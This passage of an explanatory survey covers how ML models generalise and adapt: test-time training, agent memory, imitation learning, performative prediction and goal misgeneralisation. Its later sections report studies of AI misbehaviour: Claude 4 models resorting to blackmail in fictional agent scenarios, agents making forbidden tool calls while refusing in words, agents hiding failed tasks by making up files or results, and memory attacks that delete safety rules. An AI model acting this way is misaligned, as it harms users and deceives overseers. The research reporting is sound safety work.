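Most of the benefit came from having any description that transfers to new link types. Finer distinctions added little on average and required more time and memory. They mattered far more on one dataset when the models trained from scratch on it alone, with ULTRA scoring 0.296 and MOTIF with paths of three scoring 0.684. ULTRA had given very similar codes to different link types, a problem that did not appear when models trained on several graphs.

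#### Telling "like" from "dislike"

*Flock* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with a graph of Star Wars characters in which "like" and "dislike" links form matching patterns. A model whose architecture describes link types only by their structure must give both the same code, and further training on the graph cannot change this.

The Flock system gives entities and link types temporary names. It follows random paths through the graph and labels them in the order it finds them, so "like" might be α in one run and β in the next. Within a path, the labels still show whether two links are of the same type. Flock then averages the results of several runs.

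On 220 artificial graphs designed around this problem, ULTRA, MOTIF and another model, TRIX, scored 50%, while Flock scored 100%. Kim and colleagues tested the models on their training graphs, so these scores show what each model can represent, not how well it generalises. On 54 real graphs, where the models had to find missing entities without further training, Flock's mean reciprocal rank was 0.391 and TRIX's was 0.390. But on Metafam, a dataset built to include conflicting relationships, Flock scored about 40% higher than TRIX. The loss can therefore be severe on particular graphs while barely affecting the average.

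Flock also beat TRIX by 11.2% at predicting which type of link connects two entities. Kim and colleagues attribute that gain to updating entities and link types together, so it is not clear evidence that random labels help.

*QORH* (2026) warns that some test data may overlap with the training data, because many standard test sets for new entities and link types come from two large graphs, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, on which foundation models often train. Both MOTIF and Flock trained on these graphs, so any overlap could inflate their absolute scores. It should matter less for comparisons between models that trained on the same data.

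### Why sharing can still lower the error

Separate parameters make a model more expressive, but they are useful only if there is enough data to fit them. A simple calculation shows when the added expressiveness outweighs the need for more data.

Suppose customers' true average ratings vary around a known common average with a variance of 0.25. Each individual rating also contains random noise with a variance of 1. The company has n ratings from a new customer and wants to estimate her true average. It has three options:

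- Use the common average for everyone. The expected squared error is always 0.25, which is the expressiveness loss from giving all customers the same code.
- Use the average of her own ratings. The error is 1/n.
- Combine them, with a weight of n/(n + 4) on her own average and the rest on the common one. The error is 1/(n + 4).

The 4 in the last formula is the noise variance divided by the variance between customers.

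| Ratings from the customer | Common average | Her own average | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |

When a user has given four ratings, her own average and the common average are equally accurate, and averaging them halves the error. If her ratings average 5 and the common average is 3.5, the combined estimate is 4.25.

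The combination uses the same two parameters for everyone, the common average and the number 4, but its predictions still differ between customers because its input includes each customer's own ratings. The loss of expressiveness therefore comes from leaving out information that would tell people apart, not from sharing parameters alone.

A personal embedding takes more data to estimate than a single average. Under the same assumptions, fitting an embedding of d numbers to n ratings by ordinary least squares gives an error of at least about d/n when n is much larger than d. A customer would need at least about 256 ratings for a 64-number embedding to match the common prediction, compared with four for an average. This helps explain why directly fitted embeddings did badly for film viewers with fewer than 30 ratings.

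Wu and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. On Amazon books, directly fitted embeddings ranked a book the user had chosen above one they hadn't 84.5% of the time, while IDCF-GC did so 93.8% of the time. In a film test with half the training ratings removed, IDCF-GC's error for people with fewer than five ratings was 2.5% lower than that of the best model with personal embeddings.

Personal embeddings can also draw on other users' data. When the models learned all the embeddings together, their errors on MovieLens-1M for users with few ratings were about 5% lower than with directly fitted embeddings. Developers often penalise large embeddings during such training, as Wu and colleagues do in the first stage of IDCF. The penalty pulls the embeddings of users with few ratings towards a shared default, much as the combined estimate does.

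Combining estimates helps only if the common average fits the new user. Suppose customers in the second country rate films one star higher on average, but the company still uses the first country's average. For a new customer there who has given four ratings, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of 0.375, compared with 0.25 for her own average alone.

### When more history removes the loss

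For a customer with no ratings or profile, the shared model loses nothing, because a model that learns a separate embedding for each customer has no data from which to learn hers. The shared model does worse when people with the same code have different preferences and their histories are long enough for another model to learn the difference. When histories are shorter, the shared model's lower estimation error can outweigh the loss from treating these people alike.

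Adding information to a code can never increase the expressiveness loss, and a long history can reduce it almost to zero. In the calculation above, 100 ratings leave an error of 0.0096. But the encoder has to preserve the part of the history that matters. IDCF-NN still could not tell Dina and Emil apart if they chose the same 200 films and gave them opposite ratings. A model that uses only age and job would learn nothing from their ratings, and more rounds of messages would not separate the ring from the groups of three. In these cases, developers have to change what the encoder receives or how it summarises that input.

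Preserving the information is not always enough either, because a network may be too small to act on every difference in its input. This limit also matters for large language models.

The film company can look for a loss among customers with long rating histories. It could fit a personal model to part of each customer's ratings and compare its predictions with the shared model's on the rest. If the personal models are clearly more accurate, the shared code is probably leaving out something useful. Even if they are not, the code may still fail customers in the second country, who may differ in ways that don't show up in the first country's data.

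## Can adaptation after deployment recover what is lost?

After Clara joins the film company's service, the company can add her ratings to the model's input, fit a small set of extra parameters to them, or update the whole model. Any of these can reduce the loss caused by missing information, because her ratings tell the model things it did not have in training and can separate her from other customers with the same profile. They can also reduce the loss that occurs when a model has the necessary information but is too small to use all of it at once.

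### Changing the prompt

A language model's prompt is the text it receives before it answers. In *in-context learning*, the prompt includes worked examples of the task. Given k examples and a new input, the model draws its answer from

ŷ ∼ LM( · | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

Clara's prompt would list films with her ratings and end with the film in question. The parameters stay fixed, so one copy of the model can serve everyone. The method needs only a few examples, but each one lengthens the prompt and so adds computation to every query.

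If there is too much material for the prompt, a search program can retrieve the most relevant records from a store. The store might hold manuals, Clara's past ratings or notes an agent wrote after earlier tasks, which researchers call the agent's memory. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model stays frozen while a collection of rules, empty at first, grows from one case to the next. Each query then requires a search and a longer prompt, and each new note requires another run of the model.

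### Changing the parameters

Test-time training goes further and updates parameters just before the model answers. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to language models. For an ARC puzzle with four example pairs, their procedure works like this:

1. Hide the output of one pair and use the other three pairs as worked examples. Doing this for each pair gives four practice tasks.
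2. Make more practice tasks by reordering the examples and by flipping, rotating or recolouring all the grids in the same way.
3. Adjust the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error on the practice tasks.
4. Answer the real question with the updated model, then discard the update.

The updates affect only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). It leaves each original matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

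W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain about 0.5 million, or 3% as many. A company could therefore store a separate adapter for each customer and share the rest of the model.

Other systems update the model's own weights. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) measured how long test-time training takes for two small networks, VARC with 18 million parameters and TRM with 7 million. With a small training budget, each puzzle took 1.5 to 3 minutes on one A100, a processor common in data centres. With a budget about 20 times as large, each took 22 to 30 minutes. The larger budget gave a higher score in every comparison. Half an hour of computing would be far too long for one film recommendation, but it might be reasonable for an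 adapter that the company fits once and uses for months.

Test-time training is harder when the new cases come without correct answers. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) reports that early attempts with models that handle both images and text used reinforcement learning, which adds further computation because each update requires several sampled answers.

### Preparing a model to adapt

*Meta-learning* uses past users or tasks to train a model to adapt quickly to new ones. A common procedure repeats four steps:

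1. Choose a past customer and divide their ratings into two parts.
2. Start from the shared parameters θ and make a small update using the first part: θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(θ). Here ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step.
3. Measure the updated model's error on the second part.
4. Change θ so that this error would have been smaller.

Suppose the model only has to estimate a customer's average rating, and L is half the squared error. A single rating r moves the estimate from θ to θ + α(r − θ). With the variances used in the previous section, the best starting point is the common average and the best step size α is 0.2. If the common average is 3.5 and a new customer's first rating is 5, the estimate becomes 3.8, the same as the combined estimate. Meta-learning can therefore use past customers' ratings to set how much weight a new customer's first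 rating gets.

Training needs many past customers or tasks, after which each newcomer needs only a small update. But the starting point and step size suit newcomers only if newcomers vary in much the same way as past customers. Cai and colleagues trained the shared starting weights of their reward model this way.

Developers can also train a model on many tasks presented as prompts with worked examples, and Akyürek's group compares one of its experiments to this method. It trained a single adapter on the examples from all the test tasks, instead of one adapter per task. On ARC, the shared adapter solved 24% fewer puzzles than the separate ones, probably because all the puzzles have the same format and required conflicting updates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, the shared adapter did better. Those tasks come with different written instructions, and training on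 one often helps with another.

### Why local training can help on familiar data

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specialization after Generalization* that test-time training can help even when the test cases resemble the training data and the model receives no new data. Their explanation is that even a large model has too little capacity to fit everything at once, so training it briefly on cases similar to the test case lets it fit those better while temporarily "forgetting" others.

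Their mathematical model describes each input x by a long list of concepts, Φ(x), with d₁ entries. At most s of these are active, meaning not zero. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the concepts:

f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), w⟩

The network represents the input as a much shorter list of d₂ numbers, Ψ(x), so several concepts have to share the same numbers. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in this list.

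Suppose a network uses two numbers to represent three features of a film. Comedy adds (1, 0), suspense adds (0, 1) and dubbing adds (1, 1). Comedy and suspense each raise a film's rating by one star, and dubbing lowers it by one. To predict all three effects, the last layer's weights a and b would have to satisfy a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = −1, which is impossible. If each film has just one of the features, and the three features are equally common, the weights with the lowest squared error are a = b = 0, so the network predicts that none of the features affects the rating.

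Among films without suspense, however, the weights a = 1 and b = −2 are exactly right. They even correctly predict an effect of zero for a dubbed comedy, which has the numbers (2, 1). But they would wrongly predict that suspense lowers a film's rating by two stars, so they are useful only for films without suspense.

#### The ImageNet experiment

Hübotter's group tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An existing network, CLIP, turned each photograph into 512 numbers. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learned to describe those numbers using 16 of 4,096 concepts and to rebuild them from that description. For each test photograph, the researchers trained a new last layer on only the 50 most similar training photographs. With the rebuilt numbers as input, accuracy rose from 71.26% with one shared last layer to 72.56% with these local ones.

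The 50 neighbours had about 180 active concepts between them. When the researchers let the training procedure switch concepts off, it kept about 40 on average, with no loss of accuracy. Keeping only the concepts active in the test photograph gave 71.51% accuracy, so the neighbours helped identify which concepts mattered.

Overall accuracy was higher with CLIP's original numbers, but the gain was similar. The table also gives results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for applying ten of the local layers to the whole test set.

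| Dataset | Shared last layer | Local layer, on its own test case | Local layers, on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.33% | 79.39% | 77.04% |
| MNIST | 98.57% | 99.01% | 36.38% |

The local layers did better on the cases they were made for and worse elsewhere, as the explanation predicts. The gain also shrank as models grew, on the two image collections and on text. In the text experiment, the researchers adapted Qwen2.5 language models of up to seven billion parameters by taking one training step on each of 50 similar passages. Concepts presumably have to share numbers less in larger models, so today's largest models may gain little.

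#### What the explanation assumes

For k neighbours and label noise of variance σ², Hübotter's group proves that the squared error of local training is at most of order

σ² · s · log(d₁/s) / k

This limit depends only logarithmically on the total number of concepts. With 16 active concepts, increasing the number of possible concepts tenfold from 4,096 raises the limit by about 40%. The researchers also construct a problem on which a shared last layer has an expected error of 1 − d₂/d₁, while always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 512 numbers and 4,096 concepts, the shared layer's error is 0.875. This comparison favours local training, because the guarantee for local training relies on helpful assumptions, while the shared layer's error comes from a problem built to be hard for it.

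The guarantee requires that inputs with similar embeddings also have similar concepts, that a few concepts explain each neighbourhood, and that local training finds a solution using few concepts. The ImageNet results support all three, though only for concepts that the autoencoder found. The embedding must also preserve whatever the local answer depends on. If two customers have the same embedding, they have the same neighbours and get the same local layer, so this method cannot recover information that a shared encoder has discarded.

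The experiments also use only test data from the same distribution as the training data, with labelled neighbours for every test case. When the film company opens in its second country, a new customer's nearest neighbours all live in the first. If viewers in the second country dislike dubbing and those in the first don't mind it, local training would fit the wrong rule more closely.

### Test-time training on unfamiliar puzzles

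In Akyürek's experiments, the practice tasks come from the new puzzle, so they can supply information the model never had. On the 400 public ARC test puzzles, test-time training raised accuracy from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same method reached 53.0% when it started from the direct predictor by Li and colleagues. On BIG-Bench Hard, with ten examples of each task, test-time training reached 57.8%, compared with 50.5% for in-context learning.

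The puzzles were public, so the original language model may have seen some of them. A version of the system that also wrote programs solved 61.9% of the public puzzles but only 47.5% of a less accessible set. These results are now dated, and we can't tell from them whether the models learned new rules or became better at using old ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) tried to separate the two. He trained models on 14 simple grid tasks, such as flipping a grid or shifting its contents to the right, then tested them on seven new tasks, mostly new combinations of the same operations. The table gives the share of test puzzles that a small language model solved. "Extra versions" are flipped and rotated copies of the training tasks.

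| Earlier language training | Extra versions | Test-time training | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 10% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |

A program-searching system trained on the same 14 tasks, without extra versions or earlier language training, solved 80%. The extra versions also made some test tasks familiar. For instance, flipping a "shift right" task produces a "shift left" task, and success on that test task rose from 0% to 90%. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out knowledge the model already has, and found no substantial evidence that the model learns new tasks on the spot.

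Later results by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Their VARC network solved up to 35.5% of the ARC test puzzles with no earlier training, using only transformed copies of each puzzle's own examples. The best earlier training raised this to 40.0%. Earlier training helped TRM much more, raising its score from 19.6% to 37.5%. Without earlier training, VARC had only the knowledge its designers had built into the network and the transformations, so it must have learned some rules from the examples. But VARC was shown examples about 300,000 times per puzzle, while Ouellette's model had a three-minute limit and took at most about 60 update steps.

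Test-time training remained competitive where computing was limited. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest, which built on an earlier system that used test-time training, scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that by December 2025 the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 per puzzle. Small differences between entries mean little, though, because in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), submissions of the same pretrained model scored from 3.33% to 6.67% after minor changes in procedure.

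### Agents that keep notes

An agent can also carry what it learns from one task to the next. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with a customer-service agent for a simulated bank, using a memory system made by their own company. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and had four attempts at each of 97 tasks. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, but after each attempt the agent could write a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and retrieve it later.

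With Mistral Large as the model, an agent that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded had a success rate 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When the agent was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the ratio rose to 2.6, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, these corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Notes made with one model also helped the other. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from notes made with Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points from notes made with Mistral Large.

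These gains came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. On the first attempt, the agents with memory did about as well as those without it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can remember how to handle a repeated request, but much weaker evidence that its notes help with a new kind of request. If the office assistant struggles with a new calendar program on Monday, its notes may help it use that program on Tuesday but may not help with the next new program.

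Developers can eventually train the model on such experience. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a cycle for robots in which developers record successes, failures and human interventions, identify gaps, collect more data on them, update a copy of the model offline, and release it only after it passes tests. Those tests should measure how well the robot has kept its old skills and learned new ones.

### How adaptation goes wrong

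Adaptation can fit a few records too closely. In the ImageNet experiment, the local layers correctly classified 95.2% of the neighbours they had trained on but only 79.4% of the test photographs. Neighbourhoods that were too small provided too little data, while those that were too large included irrelevant concepts. Akyürek's procedure hides examples so that the model practises predicting answers it has not been shown. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the examples without hiding any scored 51.5%, compared with 57.8% for the full method. The full method still reduced accuracy on some tasks, including evaluating logical expressions, where it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

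Forgetting is a greater problem when updates last. VARC and TRM return to their original parameters after every puzzle, so a bad update on one puzzle cannot affect the next. By contrast, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a computer-use agent that kept training on tasks chosen to address its failures. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after this training it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that mixing in old data or limiting changes to important parameters reduces such forgetting but does not eliminate it.

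#### Learning the wrong lesson

An agent can also save its own mistakes as if they were sound lessons. Tablan and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the agent write notes only after a task has ended and its result is known. If the agent learns only that it failed, they let it record what to avoid but not its guess about what would have worked.

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from successful experience. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests after gaining experience. The table gives the percentage of requests that five of the models carried out on BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks. In the last column, extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes.

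| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt had little effect by itself, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase. The notes described how to complete tasks, which made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests. Even the model that carried out the fewest harmful requests at the start got worse, though newer models may behave differently.

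#### Feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour

What a system learns from feedback depends on the people who give it. If customers praise an agent whenever it grants a refund, its memory will link refunds with success, and it may start to offer them unasked. Shao's group wrote 40 test cases in which past feedback favoured this sort of shortcut. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. The researchers designed the cases to encourage such choices, so the figure doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

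Someone could also manipulate the feedback. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that models were susceptible to both contaminated memories and biased user feedback. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an indirect attack in which someone adds many near-copies of a safety rule, so that the system's routine tidying merges or deletes the original. The survey notes that researchers have hardly studied direct attacks of this kind. Even without an attacker, a system that keeps only the notes that help it complete tasks could lose safety rules.

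#### Auditing a model that differs for each user

If the film company fits an adapter for each of its 5,000 new customers, it has 5,000 versions of the model to check. Testing the shared model before release does not test these versions, and the next update may make a test of one customer's version out of date. Storing notes instead of new parameters makes the changes readable, but reading them may not be enough to find a problem. An auditor could read every note in Zhao's experiment and find nothing harmful, because the increase in harmful actions appeared only when the agent used them.

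When a company adapts a shared model for each customer, auditors have to test the adapted system as a whole. The company could save each version of a customer's adapter or notes, run the same test requests after every update, and go back to an earlier version if the results get worse. With thousands of customers, it would probably have to test a sample, which could miss the few whose versions have gone wrong. It could instead start from the shared model for every request and add only that customer's verified ratings. This would keep mistakes from building up across updates, but the company would have to repeat the adaptation for every request.

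## What changes when the model's outputs are actions?

When the office assistant carries out a task, each command changes the screen or calendar it works with next. Its policy is the function that chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far. Testers can score a recommender on a fixed set of held-out ratings, but no such set exists for a policy because its actions determine which situations come up.

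### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, a model called a policy learns to predict the actions an expert took in recorded situations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε be the policy's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert reaches. The argument then runs as follows:

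1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets only the kinds of situation it was trained on.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it never finds its way back, which costs at most 1 per step and so at most T in total.
4. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert, is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

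For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 mistakes, while 100 separate predictions with the same error rate would contain 0.1 mistakes on average.

If all the mistakes fall on the first step, a tenth of the tasks go wrong immediately and cost 100 each, so the extra cost can reach 10. If the chance of a mistake is instead 0.001 at every step, a formula in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a limit of about 4.9. Both figures are far above 0.1.

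The growth can be even faster when actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's deviation from the expert can then grow exponentially with time. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a language-model agent's early misreading also stays in the history it reads before every later step.

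#### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
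4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The expected extra cost is then at most uTε. If u is 1, the limit for the 100-step task is 0.1. If the expert would need five steps to repair a mistake, u is 5 and the limit is 0.5.

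The comparison between 10 and 0.1 assumes that the policy's error rate can be as low in the messier situations it gets itself into as in the expert's. The limit guaranteed for DAgger also includes an added constant, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to uT, so the expert has to answer many questions. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, which brings the limit back to T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that, in the worst case, having an expert to ask gives no advantage over plain imitation.

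But many mistakes are easy to repair, and then the quadratic limit is too pessimistic even for plain imitation. An assistant that opens the wrong menu can close it again if its training included closing menus. If it always gets back to a familiar screen within three steps, the expected number of steps spent off course is only about 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3.

### Predictions that change what they predict

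An action can also change the people and systems that a model makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

The usual definition of generalisation error assumes a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that arises once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data it helps to create:

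PR(θ) = E_z∼D(θ) [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

The film company can illustrate this with numbers put into one of their examples. It wants to predict who will finish a new thriller. Let x be 1 for customers who watch crime series and −1 for the equally large group who don't. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θx. The company promotes the thriller more to people with high predictions and less to people with low ones, which affects what they do, so the true probability is

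0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx

Before the company used any predictions, 70% of crime viewers finished such films. A model fitted to those records predicts 70%, but the promotion raises the true figure to 74%. A model retrained on the new data predicts 74%, which raises the true figure to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the true figure both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

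| Model | Prediction for crime viewers | True figure | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to records from before the launch | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable under retraining | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest risk overestimates by almost seven points. It still scores best because its extreme predictions make customers easier to predict. More crime viewers finish the thriller, and fewer of the others do. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) warns that an optimal rule of this kind can favour accuracy regardless of how good the outcomes are. The formula here does not measure whether customers are happier with narrower tastes.

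Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without these conditions, it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) obtains stable *mixtures* of models no matter how the data change in response to the models. The company would pick one model at random from the mixture.

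Testing the first model on held-out records from before the launch could not have revealed any of this, because its 70% was exactly right for those records. The same problem would arise in the second country, where old ratings might show what people like but not how they respond to promotion.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent may fail in a new setting because its skills don't carry over. It may also act as skilfully as before but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

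The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. In CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

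Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward gave no basis for choosing between them. The "Save" button example has the same ambiguity. An assistant that has learned to press the button on the right may do so quickly and accurately in a program where that button is "Delete".

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary but not sufficient conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and there must be a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training and diverges from it later. They consider both easy to meet in real problems.

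The same pattern appeared in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A third earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with few keys, and in mazes with plenty it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

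In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But in the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. To add the right kind of variety, developers also have to know which two goals they need to separate, and in a real office there may be many candidates nobody has thought of.

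More recent studies try to prevent or predict the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method that aims to minimise how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in the levels where it does worst. It also checks that agents with low scores are pursuing a substitute goal rather than simply being incompetent. In the game with keys, for instance, it tracks the average number of keys agents carry. The levels used for this check have at most three chests within reach, so carrying more than three keys would suggest that an agent gives too much priority to collecting them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict what an agent will pursue in new environments from its training alone. It compares over 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 such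 environments, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes the result.

### Does safety training in chat carry over to tool use?

Developers train language models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. If most of that training consists of conversations, a model with access to tools is in an unfamiliar setting, even if every request is in plain English.

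Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found such a gap in its own training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmail, when acting as agents in fictional scenarios. They considered whether later training had rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the safety training had left a gap because nearly all of it was chat without tools. They think that in situations the safety training did not cover, the models fell back on patterns from their original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

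The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
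| Chats that advise a user with an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice chats involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma rather than the model, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like those in the test. So training in chat can carry over to actions. The content of the chats mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped substantially, even though the requests did not require the tools.

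These are a developer's tests of its own models in invented situations, and a low rate of misbehaviour in them can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

#### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compares models' refusals in text with their use of tools. It tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 trials with simulated tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the harmful request in their written answer. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. Depending on how the instructions were worded, the share of trials without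 a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

In most of the simulated workplaces, the scoring counted any use of a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden, and the researchers judged only the written answer after the last tool call. In some of the 219 cases, the model may therefore have read the data and then declined to pass it on. That is still a failure if the model should never have opened the records, but a milder one than handing them over.

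*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) finds that smaller models differ widely in how often their actions contradict their refusals in chat. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, its actions contradicted 52% of those refusals. Command-R-7B refused about as often in chat, but its actions contradicted its refusals only about a fifth as often. A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor predictor of how it will act. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rate of contradiction from 37% to 11% for a Llama model and from 25% to 3% for a Gemma model, but the rate for Qwen3-14B was still 39%.

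Testers also have to distinguish refusal from inability. "I can't open that file" may sound like a refusal when the model just lacks the right tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal only if the model objects to the harm. A test that counted both would make a model look safer than it is, because the model might carry out the harmful request once it had the tool.

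#### What later training does to safety

Training a model to be a better agent can weaken its refusals even when all the training tasks are harmless. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found this in open and closed models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that training models to search for answers gradually undid their earlier caution about harmful searches. Penalising searches that moved the model's internal state in a harmful direction restored that caution within 200 training steps, without worsening its answers to ordinary questions.

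By contrast, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains from training on tasks with tools lasted through later training for helpfulness. The paper suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap more in agent tasks than in chat. Most of its test tasks were legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, and being careful also serves the user. The result may not hold for requests that an agent should refuse outright.

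#### Honesty about failed tasks

There is less evidence on honesty. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents based on 11 language models tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because of a faulty tool or a missing source. The agents typically hid the problem by guessing results, using a different source without reporting it, or making up files. Instructions against this reduced it only a little. The experiment shows that such agents can be dishonest about their work, but measuring how much less honest they are with tools than in chat would require a matching chat test of the same models.

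### Must a robust agent know what causes what?

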